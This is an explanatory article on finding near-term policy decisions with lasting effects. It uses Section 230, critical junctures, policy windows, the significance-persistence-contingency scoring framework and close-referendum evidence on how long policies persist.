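# How to find near-term policy decisions with large long-run effects

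## What makes a policy decision pivotal

Most policy decisions have little effect after a few decades, because a later government repeals them, a court strikes them down, or events make them irrelevant. A decision is pivotal if its outcome is open and, in expectation, it changes the long-run future far more than most decisions do. Attempts to find such decisions in advance draw on political science, economics, history, and moral philosophy about future generations.

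The United States Congress once put a short-lived decision and a lasting one into the same bill. The Telecommunications Act, which became law on 8 February 1996, contained the Communications Decency Act. The latter prohibited sending "obscene or indecent" messages to anyone under 18 and knowingly displaying "patently offensive" material where minors could reach it, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Communications Decency Act of 1996*. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the day the bill became law, and people online were outraged, as the digital-rights group EFF recounts. In *Reflections on Section 230’s Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary*, the lawyer and blogger Goldman (2026) remembers internet executives who feared prison for running their services normally. A district court blocked the ban about a week after its passage, and the Supreme Court struck it down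 in 1997.

The bill also contained Section 230, an amendment that relieved online services of a publisher's liability for what their users post and left them free to moderate it. The House passed the amendment by 420 votes to 4. Goldman knows of no party to celebrate it, because the industry was preoccupied with the threat of prosecution. Section 230 survived the ruling that ended the ban. Cox, who co-wrote the amendment, describes it in *Section 230 Retrospective* (2022) as the rule that has divided liability among users, platforms and service providers ever since. It reached its thirtieth anniversary in February 2026.

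### Three conditions

A decision is pivotal when its outcome is open, the possible outcomes differ greatly, and the difference lasts. The indecency ban met the first two conditions, at least in the view of the people it threatened, but the difference was gone within a year and a half.

Section 230 is a better example, though an imperfect one. The amendment passed by 420 votes to 4, so there was probably little doubt about the outcome once it reached the floor. Any uncertainty came earlier, over whether anyone would draft it and attach it to a bill that was going to pass. The law may also have made a difference for less than the thirty years it has been in force, since the courts or a later Congress might have adopted a similar rule without it.

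The words "in expectation" in the definition mean that each possible result counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose one law has a one-in-ten chance of lasting a century and otherwise fails at once, while another is certain to last five years. The first will probably fail, but it lasts ten years on average, so it is worth twice as much as the second if both do the same good per year.

Pivotal decisions are easy to confuse with urgent decisions and with decisions about large present problems. An urgent decision has a close deadline, and trivial matters have deadlines as often as important ones do. The executives of 1996 were right to treat the ban as urgent. A decision about a large present problem may have little long-run effect. For example, a government that pays for emergency food may save many lives, and may be right to put that ahead of everything else, but the country's laws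 and institutions may look much the same ten years later whether it paid or not.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, uses "pivotal event" for a development with such an extraordinary and lasting impact that people would easily recognise it as the most important in history. Its candidates include advanced artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, a world government and a global totalitarian system. This standard is far higher than the one for a pivotal decision, and Section 230 falls far short of it. A pivotal event also need not be decided by anyone, although many decisions may contribute to it.

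Finally, a pivotal voter is someone whose vote decides the result. In a 51 to 50 vote, every member of the majority is pivotal in this sense, even if the motion is as minor as renaming a post office. Nobody was pivotal in the 420 to 4 vote.

### Path dependence and lock-in

Whether a policy decision makes a lasting difference depends largely on what happens afterward. Path dependence is the way earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) complains that scholars use the term for two separate claims. The loose version is that what happened earlier affects what can happen later, which is true of nearly everything. The strict version, which he adopts from Margaret Levi, is that each step in one direction makes it harder to turn back. Levi compares this to climbing a tree, where a climber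 can move from one branch to another but tends to follow the one on which she began.

Home video recorders are the textbook example. As more households bought VHS machines, rental shops stocked more VHS tapes, which gave the next household a reason to buy VHS and not the rival Betamax. (Some economists think VHS would have won in any case, because its tapes held longer recordings. The example is less settled than its fame suggests.)

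Pierson explains the mechanism with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. You draw a ball at random, return it with another of the same colour, and repeat until the urn is full. Almost any final mixture is possible, but within a single run the proportions settle and later draws barely change them. The expected final share of red always equals the current share, so drawing red instead of black when the urn holds *n* balls raises the expected final share by 1/(*n* + 1). That is a third for the first draw, when the urn holds two balls, and about a thousandth once it holds a thousand.

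An onlooker at the start cannot predict the final mixture of colours, and Pierson lists unpredictability among the main features of such processes. This limits the search for pivotal decisions but does not rule it out. Someone who could choose the colour of the first ball could not guarantee the result, but she would know which colour she was favouring and that the same choice would have much less effect later.

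Many social processes, unlike the urn, counteract an initial change instead of reinforcing it. When oil prices jump, for example, people save fuel and companies look for new wells, which brings the price back down. An advocate who mistakes a self-correcting process for a self-reinforcing one will expect a victory to become entrenched, but later events will override its effects.

Lock-in is path dependence so strong that an arrangement becomes very hard or impossible to reverse. A familiar example is the side of the road on which people drive. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where drivers choose a side at random until one side gets far enough ahead that everyone adopts it. Capoccia and Kelemen respond in *The Study of Critical Junctures* that the real history had more to do with power. After some years of confusion in France, an official rule introduced in Paris in 1794 required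 traffic to keep right, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the rule to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and elsewhere.

The rule of the road also shows that a decision can have a lasting result without being pivotal. The choice was open in 1794 and its result has held for over two centuries, but a country that drives on the left is about as well off as one that drives on the right. The benefit came from everybody keeping to the same side. A search for lock-in alone would return many decisions like this one.

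### Critical junctures

Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a short period in which choices are unusually open and their effects unusually lasting. In *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, Collier and Collier (1991) define critical junctures as periods of significant change that establish some directions for a country's politics and foreclose others. Capoccia and Kelemen object to making change part of the definition. They define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are substantially more likely to affect the outcome than before or after, so the old order may survive it. For example, several European democracies faced crises between the two world wars in which they could have collapsed. Some did, but the crises that others survived, helped by the decisions of governing elites, were also critical junctures.

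Only the second definition is usable in advance, because nobody can yet know whether the change will come. It also corrects a bias in what people learn from history. A list of famous turning points includes the times when something changed but omits the times when it nearly did, so it is a poor guide to how things look while the outcome is still open.

"Short" in this definition is relative, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one the following year. A juncture is also specific to an institution. A country's party system may be open to change while its form of government is not, so a claim that a moment is critical is incomplete until it says what the moment is critical for. Capoccia and Kelemen also exclude outcomes that build up slowly from a cumulative cause. Such outcomes may arrive rapidly at a tipping point, but their probability has been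 rising steadily all along, and there is no short period in which a choice was especially likely to alter them. Many decisions that look dramatic are probably of this sort, and the official signature only records a result that was already close to certain.

### Policy windows

A policy window is a limited period in which a policy change is politically possible. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who set it out in 1984. He built on an earlier theory of organisations in which solutions exist before anyone has a problem for them, and drift about until they find one. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, sums up the three "streams" that Kingdon saw running through a political system at the same time:

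- In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a thing they ought to fix, perhaps after an accident or after complaints about an existing programme.
- In the policy stream, experts and analysts work out proposals and assess which of them are feasible.
- In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood alter what leaders are willing to do.

Each stream moves at its own pace. A window opens when the three can meet, but somebody has to join them. Kingdon called the people who join the streams "policy entrepreneurs". *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes the entrepreneurs' work as showing that a solution they already favour answers a problem that has just come to attention. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), a workable proposal has to exist beforehand because attention often shifts suddenly to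 another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch. They add that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone uses them.

Kingdon compared a policy window to the launch window of a space flight, where anyone who misses it must wait for the planets to line up again. Engineers can calculate a launch window years ahead, but only some policy windows open predictably, according to the summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*. A change of government can open one. A window may close because the crisis has passed, the problem seems fixed, a key person has left, or no single alternative has emerged.

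DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 journal articles that applied the theory between 2014 and 2022, but they also repeat an earlier complaint that its users share its terms without agreeing on what they mean. Later work has qualified the theory in ways that matter for prediction. Signé reports Thomas Birkland's finding that a disaster does not automatically open a window, and that much depends on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise over the issue. Other scholars separate the window for getting a proposal onto the agenda from a later one for getting it adopted, when vetoes and party numbers matter more. Observers can also now check some indicators in advance, such as a sudden change in a social statistic or how much organised opposition a proposal faces.

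Kingdon's streams can help explain how a policy becomes law, but not how long it will last. In 1996, concern about children online and a telecommunications bill moving through Congress created an opening for both a criminal ban and legal immunity for services that screened content. Both became law, but a constitutional challenge later ended the ban, while the immunity lasted.

### Why search in advance

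By the time a decision's effects are clear, it may be too late to change it. Pierson, following Arthur, gives the example of a technology subsidy, which is more likely to change which technology eventually wins if it comes early. Campaigning and drafting laws are also more likely to affect the outcome if they happen early. Leverage, meaning how much a given effort changes the probability that a decision goes one way, tends to fall as an arrangement becomes established. Preparation also takes time, so a group that starts work on its proposal only when the opportunity arises will usually be too late. However, leverage is greatest when there is the least evidence about consequences, so some early efforts will go into decisions that turn out not to matter.

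Much of the interest in finding such decisions comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The usual reason, given by the Center for Reducing Suffering, is that the future may contain vast numbers of individuals. Given a choice between a treaty that prevents a great harm every year for ten years and one that prevents a tenth of that harm every year for a thousand years, a longtermist will choose the second because it prevents ten times as much harm in total. The Center also questions how anyone can have a lasting influence while values keep drifting, and whether "lock-in" is a well-defined concept.

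The method does not require longtermism. Someone who values only the next fifty years can use it and ignore any effects after that. A rule that lasts thirty years keeps its full score, while rules that would last a century or a millennium each count as lasting fifty years. The longtermist and the fifty-year planner will therefore disagree mainly about decisions whose effects last more than fifty years. For a choice like Section 230, they could use the same estimates of its effects up to the present day.

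The search itself has five steps, in this order:

1. List candidates. A candidate decision is one that somebody has put forward as possibly pivotal and nobody has yet scored. The list should include obscure amendments as well as the questions already in the news.
2. Score them. This means estimating how much good or harm each outcome does per year, how long it would last, and how much of that time it would have lasted anyway (its significance, persistence and contingency), and then how much leverage the available effort would have.
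3. Date their windows. Some have a date in the calendar, such as an election or the expiry of a law. For others the best anyone can do is to name the sort of event that would open them and have a proposal ready.
4. Test the forecast. The claim that a policy will last is a prediction, and the searcher can check it against how long similar policies have lasted and against the reasoning of people who expect it to fade.
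5. Choose. The options are to act now, to prepare for a later window, or to save the effort for a better opportunity, and the answer turns partly on whether one believes that the present is an unusually influential time.

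## How to score a decision's long-run effect

After listing candidate decisions, a searcher needs to estimate the value of each. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) does this by multiplying the three factors in its title, which formalises a rule of thumb from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The searcher then has to combine this estimate with their leverage over the decision, because they may be unable to influence even a very important one.

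### Three factors

The framework starts with a state of affairs that a decision brings about, such as a law being in force. Significance is the average value this state of affairs adds or removes per unit of time while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time during which it would not have existed without the decision.

*Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob, 2022) illustrates significance and persistence with choices facing the city of Oslo. The city could spend money on flu vaccines or on snow sculptures for its parks. Both effects end by spring, but the vaccines do more good while they last, so they have more significance. Stone sculptures would be less pretty than snow ones but more persistent. Contingency is low if the city already plans to buy the stone sculptures next year, because buying them now adds only one year to their time in the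 park, and nearly all the enjoyment would have happened anyway.

The algebra is short. Let *V* be the total value of the state of affairs and *T* its duration, given the decision. Let Δ*V* and Δ*T* be the differences between these and what would have happened otherwise. Then:

- Significance = Δ*V* / Δ*T*
- Persistence = *T*
- Contingency = Δ*T* / *T*

The *T*s and Δ*T*s cancel when you multiply the three, which leaves Δ*V*, the change in value. So the equation is true by definition. It is useful because someone who can't estimate a law's total value may still know roughly what it does in a year, how long such laws last, and whether another government would have passed it. MacAskill and colleagues argue that even rough estimates can help, since some events differ in value by many orders of magnitude.

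In the algebra, significance is an average over only the extra years, when the law would not have been in force without the decision. We assume for now that every year is worth the same, so this average equals the one over the law's whole life.

Most decisions change several things at once. Section 230, for example, affected how freely people could post, how much abuse they received and how large the platforms grew. MacAskill and colleagues suggest scoring each feature separately, with a negative significance for the harmful ones, and adding up the scores. They admit it is often hard to find a list of features whose values simply add.

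### Two laws

Suppose Law A does 1 unit of good a year for 40 years. If it fails now, parliament will pass the same law in 10 years, and either way it will lapse on the same date. Only 10 of the 40 years depend on the decision, so the law's contingency is 10/40, or 0.25. Law B does only 0.3 units of good a year, but it lasts 200 years, and 160 of those years depend on the decision.

| | Law A | Law B |
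|---|---|---|
| Significance (units a year) | 1 | 0.3 |
| Persistence (years) | 40 | 200 |
| Contingency | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Score (units) | 10 | 48 |
| Campaign's effect on the chance of passing (percentage points) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected gain from the campaign (units) | 0.10 | 0.048 |

Law B scores almost five times as high as Law A, although Law A does over three times as much good per year. An advocate who compared only yearly benefits would choose A.

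An advocate chooses between campaigns for the two laws, and a campaign only changes the chance that its law passes. If a law's score is *S* and a campaign raises its chance of passing by Δ*p*, the campaign's expected gain is *S* × Δ*p*. If the same budget would raise A's chance by 1 percentage point or B's by 0.1 points, the expected gain is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 units for A's campaign and 48 × 0.001 = 0.048 units for B's, so A's is about twice as large. A's campaign is better whenever its Δ*p* is more than 4.8 times B's.

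This kind of reversal is probably common, because decisions with high contingency often have low leverage. A law that some later parliament is sure to pass already has support, so a push may be enough to pass it now. A law that nobody else would ever pass may have high contingency because almost everyone opposes it. Anyone who ranks laws by the three factors alone will tend to pick hopeless causes, so leverage has to be a fourth factor.

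Even a tiny amount of leverage over a decision can be worth buying if enough is at stake. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied all the federal energy legislation of one United States Congress and estimated how much lobbying spending changed each policy's chance of enactment. The effect was statistically significant but very small. *Lobbying for Power*, also by Kang, puts it at 0.05 percentage points on average, partly because opposing lobbies cancelled each other out. The average return to the firms was still over 130 percent.

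According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, Ashwin Rode and a co-author used share prices to infer what each company stood to gain or lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill. They calculated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55 percent to 42 percent. The companies expected to gain spent more on lobbying in total, but those expected to lose had more effect per dollar.

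Thirteen points is 260 times Kang's average. Both figures measure the net effect of everyone's lobbying, so neither gives the leverage of a single group, whose own effect may be larger because opposing lobbying offsets part of it. They do show that leverage can vary between bills by more than most people would allow for when comparing the bills' merits.

### Changes by degrees

MacAskill and colleagues give a marginal version of the formula for efforts that change something by degrees, rather than by passing or defeating a law. Let *X* be whatever the effort changes, such as the budget for enforcing a law. Significance becomes the extra value from a small rise in *X* divided by the extra duration from that rise, and contingency becomes the proportional change in duration per unit of *X*. Suppose a programme does 2 units of good a year and should last 50 years, and each extra million dollars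 for its upkeep prolongs it by six months. Contingency is then 0.5/50, or 0.01 per million, and each extra million produces 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1 unit of good.

This version connects the three factors to an older framework, which Holden Karnofsky proposed for choosing among global problems. The framework considers a problem's importance (how much good it does to make progress on it), tractability (how easy progress is) and neglectedness (how little work other people are doing on it). Significance, persistence and contingency all go into importance. In Owen Cotton-Barratt's formulation, tractability is the progress that comes from a given percentage increase in work, and neglectedness is one divided by the amount of work already under way. Multiplying these two gives the progress per unit of extra work, which is leverage if "progress" means the probability that a law passes.

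Estimating leverage directly is often better than building it from these two parts. MacAskill and colleagues point out that high neglectedness favours extra work only if returns diminish, with early workers taking the easy tasks. Legislation may not have diminishing returns. A bill that needs 51 votes and has 12 is badly neglected, but the next three votes will achieve nothing unless another 36 follow.

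(The word "leverage" has other meanings in this literature. MacAskill and colleagues use it for how much easier progress is now than it is on average over the whole problem, and Capoccia and Kelemen's "temporal leverage" is a ratio of two durations.)

### How critical is a juncture?

Historians and political scientists have a related problem when they argue about which past moment decided an outcome. Capoccia and Kelemen propose a measure of how critical a juncture was, made of two quantities. The "probability jump" is how far the outcome's probability rose, with extra credit if it ended close to certainty. "Temporal leverage" is how long the legacy lasted relative to the juncture itself. One way to combine them is:

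criticalness = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) / (1 − ln *P*₁) × ln(*T*legacy / *T*juncture)

*P*₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P*₁ is its probability afterward. The divisor equals 1 if the outcome has become certain and grows as *P*₁ falls. A decision that raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.6 gets about 0.33 for its jump, while one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 gets about 0.05. (Capoccia and Kelemen are inconsistent about the legacy. In the equation it is the time between the juncture and the outcome, but elsewhere they describe it as the duration of the juncture's impact, and their German example uses the second meaning.)

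That example is January 1933, the month leading up to Hitler's appointment as chancellor. It draws on the historian Henry Turner, who argues that a return to full democracy was already impossible but a military regime was still possible. Barely more than a dozen men made the decisions, and Turner concludes that they could have chosen otherwise. The juncture lasted one month and the regime lasted twelve years, which gives a ratio of 144 and a natural logarithm of about 5.

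Because of the logarithm, temporal leverage would have risen by less than half, from about 5 to 7.3, if the regime had lasted 120 years. In MacAskill and colleagues' formula, ten times the duration means ten times the harm, if significance and contingency stay the same. Capoccia and Kelemen use the logarithm to keep junctures from scoring highest in every comparison merely because they are old. That is reasonable for settling arguments between historians, but someone estimating how much good a law will do should not compress its lifetime in this way. Capoccia and Kelemen also say they offer the equation as an aid to clear thinking and do not expect scholars to calculate scores.

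The two approaches give the same result for Capoccia and Kelemen's other example, which comes from European law. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome allowed national courts to refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official suggested it, and the negotiators might easily have left it out. The cases referred under it helped turn a set of treaties into something close to a constitution, so they consider its adoption a critical juncture. They rate the Court's rulings of 1963 and 1964 much lower, although these established that European law gives rights directly to individuals and overrides national law. The Court had a standing interest in extending its power and a steady supply of cases, so if it had not ruled this way then, it might well have done so a few years later. In the other framework, Article 177 scores high on contingency and the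 rulings score low.

Capoccia and Kelemen's measure doesn't account for value. The Paris traffic rule of 1794 could get a high score, even though it makes little difference which side of the road people use. The measure does account for openness (how uncertain the event was) and timing (how briefly anyone could affect it). MacAskill and colleagues compare a world where an event happens with one where it doesn't, and their three factors include neither. For a searcher, brevity matters less than openness. A month-long crisis does no more good than a decade of negotiation that leads to the same law, so the length of the juncture is more useful for planning when to work than for scoring.

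Neither measure includes leverage, which is how much a particular person can influence the decision. The probability of a Nazi regime rose sharply in January 1933, but that rise depended on about a dozen men, and an ordinary German without access to any of them could have done very little about it.

*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, a later proposal by García-Montoya and Mahoney, defines a critical event as one that was both contingent and causally important. They call an event contingent if it was unexpected, and measure this by the share of possible worlds in which it does not occur. Causal importance is how close the event came to being necessary and sufficient for the outcome. MacAskill and colleagues use "contingency" differently, to describe whether the effect would have existed without the event. A surprise by-election can therefore be highly contingent in García-Montoya and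 Mahoney's sense but have zero contingency in the scoring formula, if either candidate would have voted the same way.

### Where the product goes wrong

The most common mistake is to estimate the factors separately when they depend on each other. For example, a parliament may be equally likely to pass a strict or a weak version of a law. The strict version does 2 units of good a year, but its opponents repeal it after 10 years. The weak version does 0.2 units a year and lasts 100 years. Both versions are worth 20 units in total. But the average significance is 1.1 units a year and the average persistence is 55 years, which multiply to 60.5 units, about three times the correct value. MacAskill and colleagues warn about this mistake, because the average of a product is not usually the product of the averages. The safest remedy is to calculate the value in each scenario and then average those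 values.

Persistence and contingency are also linked by definition, because *T* appears in both. Suppose a researcher discovers that Law A would last 80 years instead of 40, while the delay without it is still 10 years. If she doubles the persistence but leaves contingency at 0.25, the score wrongly rises to 20. The decision still accounts for only 10 years, so contingency should fall to 0.125 and the score should stay at 10. It is often easier to skip both factors and estimate the extra years directly.

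Scorers can make a different error when value changes over time. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the value of the future as the area under a curve, and the value of an action as the area between the curve with the action and the curve without it. For Law A, this area is a rectangle 10 years wide and 1 unit high. Suppose instead that the law protects a growing population, so its yearly benefit rises steadily from 0 today to 2 units in year 40. The average over the 40 years is still 1, so a careless scorer who multiplies it by 10 years will still get 10. But the decision adds the first ten years, when the law does least, and the area for those years is only 2.5.

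MacAskill and colleagues offer another version of the formula for such cases. Significance becomes the average value over the whole life of the law, and contingency becomes the share of its total value, rather than its duration, that would not have occurred otherwise. The growing Law A then has a significance of 1, a persistence of 40 and a contingency of 2.5/40, which gives the correct 2.5. They acknowledge that this kind of contingency is harder to estimate.

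The score also depends on how the law's end date is set. The example assumed that Law A lapses on a fixed date, perhaps because the technology it regulates will be obsolete by then. If the law instead expires 40 years after it passes, passing it 10 years early gains 10 years at the start and loses 10 at the end. With a constant yearly benefit, the score is zero. With the growing benefit, early passage does harm, because the law would have done more good in the 10 years lost than in the 10 years gained.

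Ord finds the same pattern on the largest scale. If people could bring all of humanity's progress forward by a year, and the date of humanity's end stayed fixed, they would in effect exchange a year at today's level of value for a year at the final level. If the end also came a year earlier, they would lose a year at today's level. Neither result grows with the length of the future, whereas a permanent gain of a fixed size is worth twice as much if the future is twice as long. Over a long enough period, decisions that bring forward something inevitable therefore tend to score lower than decisions that change the eventual outcome.

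The formula gives harmful effects negative significance, but it is less informative when nobody knows whether an effect is good or bad. Suppose Law B is equally likely to do 48 units of good or 48 units of harm. Its expected score is zero, the same as that of a law that does nothing, although finding out which it does would be very valuable. With a 60 percent chance of good and a 40 percent chance of equal harm, its score is still only 9.6, down from 48 if the good were certain and just below Law A's. It is better to record the size of the effect and the confidence in its direction as separate numbers, so that a large, uncertain effect does not look like a small one.

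Finally, one guess can dominate the product. People can usually estimate what a law does in a year to within a factor of a few, but their estimates of how long it will last may differ a hundredfold. Suppose someone adds to the 200-year estimate for Law B a 1 percent chance that the law lasts 20,000 years. Its expected persistence almost doubles, to 398 years, and so does its score. About half of the score now comes from that 1 percent chance, which nobody has good evidence about. Jakob makes the same point about outcomes that have a probability of 1 to 5 percent and an impact a hundred times larger than that of the likely outcome.

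It can be just as hard to judge whether an outcome was avoidable. *Past and future trajectory changes* tests several historical changes for whether they were lasting, avoidable and morally important. India's caste system is clearly lasting and important, but it is much harder to establish whether it was avoidable. Ancient Persia, Greece and Rome seem to have had weaker versions that did not survive. This suggests that the Indian outcome was avoidable, though conditions peculiar to India may have made it inevitable.

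### Ranges and separate rankings

One remedy is to replace each uncertain number with a range and see whether the order changes. If Law B might last anywhere from 50 to 800 years, with the other factors fixed, its score is between 12 and 192. Even the low end is above Law A's score of 10, so we can rank the two scores without knowing how long B would last. But the ranking of the campaigns does depend on how long B would last, because B's campaign would be worth between 0.012 and 0.192 units, and A's would be worth 0.10.

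Another remedy is to compare all the options on one criterion before moving to the next. Luthin and Beyer, in *Finding the most promising climate change policies to work on*, describe how the Berlin think tank Future Matters does this. It drops the obvious non-starters, then ranks the remaining policies on impact, effort, feasibility, neglectedness and fit with its own skills. The best policy on each criterion gets 100 points and the others get points in proportion. Future Matters then multiplies each policy's scores together, with effort counting against the policy.

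The points are there because people have little sense of scale. Luthin and Beyer cite a 1991 survey that asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A ranking without points has a similar defect because it doesn't record whether one policy is slightly better than another or ten times better.

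Laws A and B come out like this:

| | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | 100 | 30 |
| Persistence | 20 | 100 |
| Contingency | 31 | 100 |
| Leverage | 100 | 10 |

Multiplying the points in each column still puts A ahead by about two to one, because the points keep the original proportions. The table adds no information, but it lets someone who prefers B see that A wins because of the 10 in the last row, and argue about that number.

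A scorer who multiplies Future Matters' criteria of contingency and neglectedness may count one fact twice, because a policy that other groups are about to win anyway is low on both. Luthin and Beyer recommend estimating feasibility separately for proposal, committee, adoption and implementation. This is good advice because the probabilities multiply. A policy with a 70 percent chance at each of the four stages, given that it has passed the ones before, has only a 24 percent chance overall.

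They also describe how the method led Future Matters in 2023 to recommend an EU–India partnership on low-carbon steel, when most European advocates were concentrating on India's coal and electricity. Indian steelmaking could emit up to 125 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2100 if it develops conventionally. In January 2026 the EU and India agreed to cooperate on cleaner heavy industry, with a focus on steel. Future Matters says it was one of several groups involved. One success, chosen by the think tank itself, is weak evidence that scoring works better than experienced judgement, but it does show that the method can identify a neglected subject before the opportunity arises.

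With only two options, it can be quicker to find the value at which the better option changes. If the other estimates for Law B hold, campaigning for it beats campaigning for Law A only if Law B would last more than about 417 years. An advocate who leans toward B can then check whether any comparable law has lasted that long, instead of refining the estimate of B's yearly benefit.

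## How long policies last and what would have happened without them

Official records usually show how long a past policy lasted. It is harder to establish how much of that time depended on the decision to pass it, because this requires cases where a similar policy failed to pass and somebody tracked what happened next.

### Why policies last, and what ends them

Policies last partly because the people who benefit defend them. A farm subsidy is worth a lot to each farmer but costs each taxpayer little, so farmers organise to keep it and face little organised opposition from taxpayers.

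A policy can also create its own defenders. Foster, in *Persistent unilateral action*, applies this idea to orders that presidents issue without new legislation. Many people think such orders are easier to reverse than laws because their legal standing is weaker. Foster suggests another reason. Presidents may act alone because the groups that want the policy are weak, and that weakness also makes it easy for a successor to rescind the order. But an order that changes which groups have power can survive a successor determined to end it.

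For example, the Justice Department under President Obama told federal prosecutors in memos to mostly leave state-legal cannabis alone. Attorney General Jeff Sessions, who opposed legalisation, rescinded the memos in January 2018, but two years later the department had apparently not resumed enforcement. By contrast, presidents of one party drop the Mexico City policy, which denies American aid to foreign organisations that promote abortion, and presidents of the other bring it back.

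People also make plans that depend on a policy and would lose out if it ended, which is path dependence in Pierson's strict sense. For example, a family that pays more for a house because mortgage interest is tax-deductible will lose money if the deduction ends.

Repeal usually needs the agreement of several bodies as well. If a committee, two chambers and a president must all consent, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of doing so, then repeal succeeds one time in sixteen. (The chances are rarely independent, because one party may control all four.)

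Finally, a proposal tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then falls back toward its normal level. Opponents of a policy that passed move on to other things, and so do supporters of one that failed.

The first two explanations apply only to policies that pass, because a failed proposal has no beneficiaries and nobody has invested in it. Fading attention and the need for many parties to agree also help to explain why failed proposals stay failed. If proposals that narrowly failed usually became law a few years later, we would have reason to doubt that these two factors matter much.

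A policy can end when its opponents win control of every body whose consent they need to repeal it, as sometimes happens after a landslide election. A court may also strike a law down, as the Supreme Court did with the 1996 ban on online indecency. Some laws expire on a date written into them, and others become pointless because the technology or danger they addressed has disappeared.

A policy's practical effect can also end before or after the policy legally does. The cannabis memos stopped applying in 2018, but their effect continued. A ban can remain law after the police have stopped enforcing it. A searcher should normally count how long the practical effect lasts.

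### Close votes

Comparing policies that passed with policies that failed would normally be misleading, because the ones that passed were more popular. A popular policy is more likely to survive, and more likely to pass later if it fails the first time. In *Persistence in Policy*, the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff avoids this problem by looking only at close votes. A measure that gets 50.4 percent of the vote has about as much support as one that gets 49.6 percent, and bad weather on polling day could account for the difference, but only the first becomes law. In this method, called a regression discontinuity design, economists compare cases just above a threshold with cases just below it and attribute the jump in later outcomes to crossing the threshold.

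Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that American voters decided in close referendums since 1900. Each result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which was usually 50 percent. He then traced the legal history of each policy to see whether it, or a version of it, was in force in later years.

Narrowly passing, rather than narrowly failing, made a policy about 40 percentage points more likely to be in effect 20, 40 or even 100 years later, according to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a Stanford IRISS summary of his dissertation. After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in effect, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies were adopted within the first few decades, after which the rate of adoption levelled off.

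Both numbers matter for scoring because only the 40-point gap between them depended on the vote. Four in five of the winning policies were in force in the hundredth year, but about half of those would have been in force then even if they had narrowly lost. Looking only at the winners would therefore overstate the vote's effect.

Neither Freitas-Groff's rating of a policy's importance nor official projections of its effect on the budget predicted how long the effect of passage lasted. This is evidence against the explanation that the lasting policies are trivial ones nobody bothered to repeal. Results were similar across subjects and political leanings. Excluding policies that had arguably become obsolete from the analysis made the effect larger, because legislatures often repeal such policies.

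The effect of passing a policy faded faster for policies that had more news coverage before the election cycle or that directly affected more people. Freitas-Groff thinks fading attention fits the data best. He finds no evidence that voters change their minds after a policy passes or that having a policy in place increases support for it over time. The first two explanations above are therefore less likely to hold in general, though they may still hold for particular policies such as pensions.

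The study covers close votes, and a policy with much wider support is more likely to pass eventually. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect of passage after 100 years is about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 percent support. His samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums show a similar pattern, though the samples are much smaller and cover fewer years. Policies that lawmakers can adjust by degrees seem to persist less. When a tax or a bill in Congress fails, a weaker version often passes later, so the original defeat may matter less than it seems.

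The method may also miss substitutes. If voters reject a ban on battery cages, the legislature might later pass another law that shrinks the egg industry, and the study would record only that there was still no ban. Freitas-Groff suspects such effects are small, because they should be much more common in some policy areas than in others, but he sees little variation between areas.

#### What a campaign adds

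The 40-point gap measures the effect of a few more votes for a proposal already on the ballot. If the proposal loses, its supporters can try again, and any later success narrows the gap.

If an advocate is considering a campaign for a proposal that nobody else would take up, there may be no attempt to pass it without her. Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful campaign of this kind raises the chance that the policy is in force later by around 60 percentage points. The estimate relies on a fairly strong assumption, that passing on the fifth attempt has the same later effect as passing on the first. Still, it is hard to dispute that a campaign makes more difference when nobody else is waiting to try again.

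Freitas-Groff says charities that fund policy work typically assume a victory adds about five years of the policy or brings it forward by about five years. His results imply that this is too low by a factor of ten or more. The five-year figure may partly be a rough allowance for other things that reduce the benefit, such as substitutes, weak enforcement, or a problem that would have solved itself. He accepts that the length of the effect is related to its yearly size, and has suggested that 50 to 100 years would be reasonable where his results alone seem to imply about 150.

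### A constant chance of reversal

In the simplest model, every policy has the same chance *r* of ending in any year, so its expected duration is 1/*r* years. A 2 percent yearly chance gives 50 years, and a 4 percent chance gives 25. Most policies end sooner than the average because a few last much longer. At 2 percent a year, half end within about 34 years, but nearly 2 percent last at least 200 years.

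A decision can also stop mattering because the other side's outcome changes. Let *u* be the yearly chance that a policy in force ends, and let *a* be the yearly chance that a rejected one comes into force. Assume that either can happen repeatedly. Each year, the difference between having passed the policy and having rejected it shrinks by a fraction *u* + *a*, so passage adds on average:

extra years in force = 1 / (*u* + *a*)

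If the yearly chance of repeal when the policy is in force and the yearly chance of adoption when it is not are both 2 percent, the policy lasts an average of 50 years each time it is in force, but the original decision adds an average of only 25 years. Someone who knew only the repeal rate would overestimate the decision's effect by a factor of two.

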